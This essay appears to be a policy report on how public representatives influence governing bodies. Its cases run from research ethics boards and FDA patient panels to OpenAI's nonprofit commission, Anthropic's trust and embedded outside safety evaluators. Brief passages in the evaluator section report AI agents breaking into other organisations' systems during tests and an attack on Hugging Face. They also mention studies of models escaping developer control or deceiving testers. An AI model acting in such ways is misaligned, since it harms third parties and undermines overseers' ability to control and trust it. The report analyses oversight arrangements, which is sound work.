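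Colleagues rarely vote independently with even odds of saying yes or no. If each of the eight still votes independently but has a 70 per cent chance of backing the director's proposal, they split evenly about 14 per cent of the time. If each has a 90 per cent chance, they split evenly about once in 220 votes. If five of them always vote together, they form a majority and her vote never changes the result.

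More seats for public members help only if the other members are divided. The table shows how often public members voting together would decide the result on a committee of nine.

| Public members | If the others vote independently at random | If five others always vote together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | Never |
| Two | 55% | Never |
| Three | 78% | Never |

A project's committee is probably closer to the right-hand column. The same director may have hired most of its members, and all of them depend on the same grant. The representative can still persuade one of the five, but she could do that even if she had no vote.

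A public representative can still use her powers of access, dissent and delay effectively when the committee majority is united against her. Access to draft plans lets her raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a vote usually comes after the staff have settled on one option. A dissent or a delay takes the dispute to the council, where the committee majority has no votes.

A vote can even weaken her. Once she has voted for a plan, or voted against it and narrowly lost, the director can tell residents that their representative took part in the decision. Members of a governing board normally owe duties to the organisation, including confidentiality, which may conflict with reporting to the council. The main advantage of a vote is that colleagues find it harder to leave a voting member out of the meeting, but a right to attend and receive the papers would achieve much the same.

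Delaying or publicising a decision may fail to change it, because a patient director can wait and a foundation that cares little about its reputation can ignore bad press. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's list of ways to constrain international organisations, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes supervision, courts and reputation, all of which could help a representative. It also includes control of the budget, but in a privately funded project the foundation has that control, not the public. A representative's influence therefore depends heavily on whether anyone outside will act on what she reports.

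### Outsiders on research ethics boards

American universities and hospitals have for decades included lay members on the institutional review boards that decide whether research on people may go ahead. Federal rules require each board to have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one with no tie to the institution, though one person can meet both requirements. An institution usually recruits the outsiders who will check its work, as a foundation might. But a review board can stop a study, so it has more power than most people a foundation would invite into a project.

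The rules require an outsider to be present but don't specify whom she represents. Between 2007 and 2009, Klitzman interviewed 46 people at 34 institutions, most of them chairs or administrators, and found them confused about whom the outsider should represent. Boards often found community members by word of mouth. Their recruits included a medical malpractice lawyer, a retired research director and a former administrator of the same board. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (2025) similarly warns that lay members may have close ties to the university or have had long scientific careers.

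Outside members can be captured through friendly cooperation with the institution. One chair praised clergy on his board for telling their congregations about the institution's studies and helping to recruit participants. Klitzman objects that this was not why the rules put outsiders on boards, and that the practice could create a conflict of interest. The clergy may have sincerely thought the studies worthwhile, but a member who recruits for a study is badly placed to tell the board that it is too burdensome for participants.

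A board may include a representative without listening to them. Klitzman describes a survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 members from 11 boards, in which 88 per cent had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists and 78 per cent wanted more education. The members had served for an average of 8.4 years, and 72 per cent had advanced degrees. The survey may understate the problem, because the people who felt worst may already have left.

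Nonscientist members at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had a better experience. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* surveyed 28 of them, and 89 per cent replied. They felt that other members listened to them, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*. But some of them worked for the agency, so they may have felt at ease partly because they were not outsiders. Nearly three-quarters thought their main duty was to review consent forms, which explain a study to people who might join it.

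In *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) taped 17 meetings, which gives better evidence of what happened than memories do, and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Community members seldom led the review of a study and were hesitant to do so. When they shared a review, they were less active than other members in the same role. They participated much more when they had no assigned role, focusing on what the consent form disclosed. The researchers concluded that these members offered a nonscientific view more than they represented a community.

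This is still useful, because a doctor who knows every term in a consent form cannot easily read it as a frightened patient would. The scoping review also cites a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than federal rules would, which suggests that lay members may notice dangers that professionals take for granted. But if residents wanted the laboratory to study something else, clearer leaflets would be only a modest gain.

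Outsiders' influence on decisions seems to depend on what they ask for. Barton, Thominet and colleagues (2018), in *Do Community Members Have an Effective Voice in the Ethical Deliberation*, observed one board that reviewed behavioural research. Its community members were effective when they spoke about whether a study complied with the rules, but ineffective when they spoke for their African-American community and asked the board to consider more minority research sites and participants and take fuller account of the community's attitudes.

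One board is a small sample, but its experience supports writing values into a project charter. A member can persuade her colleagues more easily by showing that a study breaks a rule they already accept than by asking them to care about something new. For example, if a charter requires half the sensors to serve poorer districts, a representative who objects to the site map can argue that it breaks the charter. Strict rules would protect people from foreseeable problems, such as keeping samples too long, even without a representative, but someone still has to notice problems that no rule covers.

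One of Klitzman's interviewees, a chair, said his board gave extra weight to community members when deciding whether to postpone a study, and would postpone one if the consent form was unclear. He may have flattered his own board. But by his account, community members had something close to a power of delay, because their objections could get a study postponed even though they could not outvote the scientists.

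Some institutions have tried giving outsiders more seats on review boards. AAHRPP's *University of Utah IRB* reports that only two of the ten members of a university board called Panel C are scientists. The others can outvote them on behalf of the community and disadvantaged groups. An expert quoted in *IRBs may be less effective if policies fail to address psychological dynamics* would reserve at least a quarter of the seats on every board for community members and make one of them co-chair. But Sengupta says in Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* that a board's culture will change only if its scientists respond differently to lay members, and that the chair has to lead this.

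Biosafety committees, which review work with recombinant DNA and dangerous organisms, are closer in subject to pandemic defence. They grew out of the same worries that led Cambridge to set up its board. Federal guidelines require at least five members, two of whom have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Two outsiders can at least support each other in a meeting. But the institution appoints the whole committee, and the other three members can outvote them if there are only five.

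### Patients at the drug regulator

During the AIDS epidemic, activists campaigned publicly to demand that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider patients' experience in disputes about how to run drug trials. The agency began a patient engagement programme in 1988, and the first Patient Representative had joined one of its advisory committees by 1993. The programme has since grown to more than 200 representatives, according to *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026). Many of the agency's committees also have a consumer representative, who can vote.

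The FDA prepares the patients who advise it better than many ethics boards prepare their outsiders. It trains them in its procedures, checks them for conflicts of interest, and pays their travel costs and lost salary when they attend meetings. They advise on which outcomes a trial should measure, how a drug's label should describe it, and how much risk patients would accept for relief. Lenhart compares this last judgement to deciding what error rate is acceptable in an AI system. The judgement also closely resembles deciding how many false alarms residents would tolerate.

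FDA staff say that patients ask questions nobody else would, and that these questions sometimes change how clinicians think. This is reasonable evidence that experts listen, though it comes from the agency that runs the programme. There is less evidence that patients change decisions. Lenhart does not say how many decisions patients changed, if any, and she reports that patients have complained of not knowing what effect they had. She wants any similar programme for AI to measure the representatives' influence on final decisions.

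A patient representative at the FDA also benefits from the agency's power to keep a drug off the market, because a company has to take seriously any objection the agency adopts. A representative inside a private project advises the people who run it. To have similar influence, she needs a council or regulator that can refuse the project something it needs, such as access to the sewers.

Lenhart's proposal would use this kind of power. She wants people affected by automated decisions about jobs, housing or schooling to advise the government when it buys AI systems, because a company that wants the contract would have to respond. She thinks the approach works best on specific uses of AI, where people can judge a system in its setting. People could probably judge a sewage network this way, but probably not a grant for the mathematics of AI alignment.

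### Public directors in private companies

Presidents have also appointed directors to the boards of private companies. The Pacific Railway Act of 1864 let the president appoint five of the twenty directors of Union Pacific, which was building part of the first railway across the United States. Shareholders chose the other fifteen. The government's directors could not own shares. Each committee included at least one of them, and they reported to the Secretary of the Interior.

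On paper the design was good, because the directors had independence, access and someone to report to. Yet insiders still paid inflated prices to Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they controlled, and this became a national scandal in 1872. Five directors could not outvote fifteen, and a report to a minister protects the public only if the minister acts on it. The directors may have prevented other abuses that nobody can count, so the case does not prove they were useless, but it suggests that access and a reporting line are not enough.

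When Congress created the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it let the president appoint three public directors to the fifteen-member board, but did little to explain how their job differed from that of the other twelve. This put them in an awkward position, because a company director must serve the company, whose interests might differ from the public's.

For many years, the US president appointed five of the eighteen directors of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The Bush administration stopped filling those seats in 2004, after arguing that they encouraged investors to think the government stood behind the company. The public directors may have given useful advice, but they also lent the company some of the government's credibility. A foundation could likewise gain credibility from having a public representative, even if it ignores the representative's advice.

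Like a private AI-funded project, all three companies served a public purpose while private owners kept control. However, they were huge businesses whose shareholders expected profits. A nonprofit that tests sewage has less reason to hide things from its public representative, except perhaps its failures.

### Worker directors in Germany

The strongest evidence that a minority on a board can change outcomes comes from worker directors in Germany. Before August 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The law then changed to exempt new companies with fewer than 500 employees, while most existing companies of that size had to keep their worker directors.

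In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used this change to compare stock corporations founded shortly before it with those founded shortly after. They made the same comparison for limited liability companies, which the change did not affect, to allow for other differences between the two periods. The founding date largely decided which stock corporations had worker directors, so this method is much better than comparing companies that chose to have them with companies that did not.

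Worker directors did not raise wages, even though higher pay was the most obvious goal of the people who elected them. They did lead companies to build up more capital, such as buildings and machinery, and to outsource less of their work. The economists found no clear effect on profits.

They probably did not do this by winning votes, because the shareholders' directors could outvote them by voting together. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining suggest that workers may have bargained over investment, or that regular meetings improved communication between the two sides. Either explanation supports the view that taking part in discussions early can matter more than having a vote.

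The German result applies only partly to a single public representative. Worker directors held a third of the seats and represented people who knew the business and whose cooperation managers needed every day. Residents whose sewage is tested have much less to bargain with. They are also harder to organise, since most will think about the network only when an alarm goes off.

### What influential representatives seem to need

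A representative's ability to change a decision appears to depend most on having a constituency that can act. German workers had one, as did AIDS activists before they joined an FDA committee. Many members of ethics boards could not say whom they represented. The public directors of Union Pacific reported to a minister, but no organised group was ready to put pressure on him if he did nothing. These cases differ in many other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Still, a council appointing a representative should also connect her with tenants' groups, patients' groups and others who would notice if the project ignored her.

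Having more representatives helps, but Union Pacific shows that even a quarter of the seats may not prevent serious abuse. For a large project, two representatives would probably be better than one. Each could confirm the other's account of a meeting, and a scientist's impatience would be easier to bear with a colleague present. They could also disagree openly, which might represent a divided city more accurately. For a small grant, a second representative would cost too much, and one person with direct access to the council would have to be enough.

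Training has support from both the ethics boards and the FDA. But training can also teach members to think like everyone else. One ethics board member told Klitzman that her only instruction was to do what everyone else was doing. Training by the project's own staff carries a similar risk, because they will teach the representative which questions they consider sensible. This is another reason to let her consult an independent expert.

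These cases provide less evidence about whether independent pay changes what representatives say. The Union Pacific directors owned no shares and still failed to protect the public. Compensation does let people without savings serve, and the FDA's practice of replacing lost salary seems fair. Independent pay may still be worth having, but it does not ensure that decision-makers listen to representatives.

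A foundation with 40 testing projects could produce better evidence than most of these cases offer. It could ask the councils to appoint representatives to 20 projects chosen at random in the first year, and to the other 20 in the second. Outside researchers could compare where the two groups put their sensors, how they set their alarms and how residents felt about the results. Counting how often a director changed a draft after the representative objected would not be enough on its own, because a director who expects objections may deal with them before writing the draft. That effect would show up only in comparison with projects that had no representative.

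## What public input has changed at AI companies and their foundations

OpenAI and Anthropic have invited outsiders to advise or check them since 2023. They have consulted community leaders about grants, asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave, and let safety researchers into their offices. Anthropic has also given a group of trustees power over its board. Donors who ask to act without a public mandate are in effect asking people to trust that they will listen. A trial across 40 testing projects would take years, but these cases already offer some evidence of whether donors listen.

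### Ten recommendations for OpenAI's nonprofit

In April 2025, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were still reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, the company convened a commission to advise on its nonprofit's philanthropy. Its five members included Robert Ross, who had led a large Californian health foundation, and the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. OpenAI's board later called the commission independent but did not explain how the company had picked the members.

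The members of the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) decided for themselves whom to consult. They held roundtables and local listening sessions and invited written answers. The commission counts the 100 organisations it heard from as representing more than 7 million Americans, but it engaged only about 500 people directly. Most of the listening sessions it quotes took place in California, and the members acknowledged that they had started where their own ties were strongest. That is a sensible way to start, though OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity. Some communities also told the commission that they doubted its process, because earlier researchers had taken their knowledge and earlier consultations had included them only symbolically.

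The commission delivered ten recommendations in July 2025. In reply, OpenAI's board thanked the members, called the contributions of community leaders and frontline workers "valuable input" and promised to keep listening, but did not commit to any of the recommendations. The table compares each recommendation with what the Foundation had visibly done by late 2026. The Foundation may have adopted some rules without announcing them.

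| Recommendation | What the Foundation had visibly done |
|---|---|
| 1. A binding charter of mission and values, covering grants, staffing and products | No public sign of one beyond the existing mission |
| 2. Investments that match the mission, and a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets | Nearly all its wealth was still in OpenAI, and no valuation was public |
| 3. An independent board, secure funding and continued supervision by attorneys general | A 26 per cent stake and binding terms with the attorneys general, but most directors also sat on the company's board |
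| 4. Sustained investment in local organising, health, education and housing | Large health grants and smaller community grants |
| 5. An emergency fund for struggling civic groups, designed with community partners | The People-First AI Fund, which has a different purpose |
| 6. Better public understanding of AI | Some grants to libraries and newsrooms |
| 7. Long-term grants based on trust, term limits for grantmaking staff and a promise that humans will lead | Unrestricted grants, but no public sign of the other two |
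| 8. Long-term support for trusted groups, innovation labs and open calls | An open call for community groups, but none for resilience |
| 9. Money and staff for rapid responses | No public sign of a standing reserve |
| 10. Formal community feedback, a record of what it changed and ways to dissent | Outside advisers reviewed community applications, but there was no public sign of the rest |

Seven of the ten recommendations have at least a partial match, but this probably overstates the commission's influence. For the third recommendation, the attorneys general's power to withhold consent to the restructuring explains the new terms better than anything the commission wrote. The Foundation's $100 million for hepatitis C work matches the fourth, but according to the commission's own report, OpenAI staff were already developing a way to improve hepatitis C care.

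The Foundation followed the commission's advice most closely on who should receive money and least closely on who should decide. Participants at a Southern California session had said that OpenAI should help communities "meaningfully govern" and take part in deciding how to distribute its resources. The tenth recommendation offered a practical response to that demand and would have cost very little to carry out. The Foundation could list on its website each piece of advice, what the board did about it and why.

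### The People-First AI Fund

The commission's clearest effect was the People-First AI Fund, a community fund that began on its recommendation. In 2025 the fund gave $40.5 million to 208 groups, an average of about $195,000 each. In 2026 it gave $50 million to 163 groups in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000.

The grants are unrestricted. The commission had wanted this because groups that must copy a donor's language and targets become less willing to experiment. The OpenAI Foundation also lets recipients use any company's AI tools or none. One 2026 recipient, JustFix in New York, is exploring tools that would help renters understand their rent records, with renters and organisers shaping the work. The Foundation says community feedback and lessons from the first round led to the fund's three priorities: support services, arts and journalism.

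But the fund differs from the emergency fund that the commission described. The commission wanted to rescue youth groups, local media and organisers whose other donors had withdrawn, without slow grant cycles. The Foundation set up a competition for groups interested in AI. A food bank that only needed to survive the winter might have fared better under the commission's plan. Most of the 2026 recipients were also new to the fund, which spreads the money more widely but is hard to reconcile with the commission's call for multi-year support.

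Recipients control how they spend their own grants, but that gives them no say in the rest of the Foundation's giving. The two rounds total $90.5 million, or about 54 cents for every $1,000 the Foundation held at the end of 2025.

Nothing comparable is visible in the resilience programme, although the commission asked the nonprofit to fund independent safety research and hubs where labour, human rights and other civic groups could test AI systems for dangers. Zaremba's plans include independent evaluators, which matches the first request, but in his essay, community groups have no part in choosing or carrying out the work.

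The commission also wanted young people to have "a real role" in shaping how the nonprofit uses its resources. A panel of teenagers and parents could help choose the questions for the programme's research on young people and AI without being given information that terrorists could use.

### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

AI companies have given ordinary people a more direct say in how their models behave. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000, under a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, to teams that would design and test ways for the public to help set rules for AI systems. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts chose the ten. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it, at least for now.

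One of the teams, Konya and colleagues, described its method in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). Members of the American public discussed online how an AI assistant should handle each of three difficult subjects: medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Software looked for points of agreement among people who usually disagreed, and an AI model turned these into draft guidelines. Experts and members of the public revised the draft before a final vote. Between 75 and 81 per cent of participants supported the resulting guidelines, and support was at least 70 per cent in every group the team examined, including both main political parties. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000.

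These were rules for a chatbot, and people may agree on the wording of a rule but disagree about how to apply it. Still, for the price of one of OpenAI's ten grants, the Foundation could run about ten such exercises on how to divide its resilience budget.

OpenAI did not adopt the teams' guidelines as binding rules. It set up a small team to continue the work, and in August 2025 it published the results of a survey of about 1,000 people in several countries. Participants ranked different answers to contested questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI decided which changes to make. It revised some passages in response and explained why it was postponing or rejecting other changes. The revisions came more than two years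 after the first call for ideas.

Anthropic ran a more ambitious experiment in 2023, with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a set of written principles. At the time, a model compared possible answers and learned to prefer those that fitted the principles. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, tested what would happen if the public wrote one.

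Huang, Siddarth and colleagues explain the method in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, income and region, used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers kept statements that both groups tended to support and dropped those that split the groups, such as statements about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights.

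About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests and were rated about equally helpful and harmless. But the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test, especially about disability and physical appearance.

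This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules. It is weaker evidence that they had much control, because the researchers supplied the first statements, removed and merged others, and rewrote those that remained to suit the training method. A technique that keeps only points of agreement also leaves the company to settle the hardest conflicts over values.

The clearest lasting change was a single principle about respecting disability rights. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added this principle from the experiment. Anthropic had shown that a public constitution was workable, but it did not hold another public vote when it replaced its constitution in January 2026. Its own staff wrote the new, much longer document and asked experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology for comments.

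Both companies consulted the public about a model's behavior and principles, but neither let the public decide which models to build or when to release them. A foundation would be doing the same if it let residents edit the terms of a grant for virus sensors but did not ask whether they would rather spend the money on clinics.

### A trust with power over Anthropic's board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has far more formal power than a commission or a survey. Its trustees hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the Trust is meant to have five members, with expertise in subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

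In October 2026 the physicist Christopher Stubbs filled one of two vacant seats on Anthropic's trust, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. He joined the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and that trustees may not have a financial stake in the company. The ban on financial stakes removes an obvious conflict of interest. But no legislature, assembly or community group has a part in choosing the trustees, and the public has no way to remove them, even though they may care a great deal about its interests. In this respect they are more like the trustees of a museum than a representative a city council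 might appoint.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to prepare for selling shares to the public, and journalists used it to work out how much power the Trust has. The company's seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected to do so, and replace any who refused.

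*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one blogger's reading of a long legal document, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust could stop outside investors from pushing Anthropic away from its mission, but it could not stop founders and employees who agreed with each other. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and he expects it to matter more once enough founders have left.

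The Trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. There is no publicly known case of the Trust forcing the company to change a decision about safety. It may still influence those decisions, because managers who know that trustees can replace the board may avoid proposals the trustees would dislike. But outsiders can't tell whether the Trust is quietly preventing bad decisions or approving whatever it sees.

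The Trust's powers concern the company's board, so they do not cover the money that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away. A founder could spend a billion dollars on pandemic defence without any trustee's agreement.

### Safety researchers inside the companies

The newest arrangement places outside evaluators inside AI companies, which makes it the closest existing equivalent to a public representative. In September 2026, after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside evaluation of their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is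 safe* (2026) reports.

The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company from inside while doing other significant business with it. Accenture may do the work honestly, but it could lose a valuable customer if its report is critical.

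METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has a stronger position. By 15 October, six of its staff had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what was removed.

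METR seems to have won some of this by bargaining. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The source is anonymous, but the final terms do give METR considerable freedom.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. It has the least freedom to speak of the evaluators, though its work is the closest to pandemic defence. Some caution is reasonable, but narrow redactions could remove dangerous details without giving Anthropic control over the whole review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

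OpenAI moved more slowly. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles it published for outside assessors in September included time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The terms differ a good deal. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to escape their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the arrangement. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but may not remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing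 anything it learns only from conversations with employees.

Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests, under conditions set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment. It may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. A full version of its findings goes to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release.

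METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

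Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

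Access to employees is less useful to outside evaluators if the employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak, and employees who are afraid are unlikely to mention a problem that evaluators haven't asked about.

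Evaluators also need time. When researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had six days on site at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A representative in a virus-testing project who received a thousand pages the day before a decision would similarly lack the time to review them properly.

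Transluce was due to start in early December, so its six weeks would end in January 2027 at the earliest. It is too soon to know whether its findings will change anything. Even if they do, evaluators cannot stand in for the public. They can report that a model deceives its testers one time in a thousand, but whether that is too often depends on what people stand to gain and lose, and nobody has asked the evaluators to decide that on the public's behalf.

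### For show, or too early to tell

Critics who call such exercises participation for show can point out that the company usually picks the outsiders, frames the question and decides what to do with the answer. Companies can reply that the methods were untested and that it would be foolish to let them settle a large decision. This reply is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

The excuse that a first attempt had to be small is most convincing for the evaluators. Giving outsiders access to unreleased models and training data is a security risk, and a six-week pilot is a reasonable way to discover what goes wrong. Transluce will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organizations plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access. If it never happens, or the access does not grow, the same excuse will be hard to make again.

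The reply is less convincing for public input on how models behave. By the end of 2023 both companies had evidence that ordinary Americans could produce workable rules quickly, and one of the methods was cheap. OpenAI did follow up with its survey and gave reasons for what it rejected. But neither company went on to make the public's decisions binding for even one category of rules. OpenAI could, for example, have let the public decide how its models discuss vaccines, with an exception for dangerous errors.

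The charge of participation for show fits the nonprofit commission best, but it is still too harsh, because more than 350 grants to community groups followed. The board never answered the recommendations one by one, although OpenAI has done this elsewhere. Before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had tested the harm the models might do if someone deliberately retrained them. It changed the final tests on their advice, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave its reasons for rejecting the others.

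The gpt-oss assessors were technical experts improving a method that OpenAI had already chosen. That kind of advice is easy to accept, as was a principle about disability that hardly anyone would oppose. Outsiders have found it harder to win changes that would reduce a company's control, and those who succeeded usually had something they could withhold. The attorneys general could refuse their consent. The campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the commitments the attorneys general won cover the kind of safety decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR could decline to endorse an evaluation it did not trust. The 500 people who spoke to the nonprofit commission had given their advice before the board decided anything, so they could no longer withhold it.
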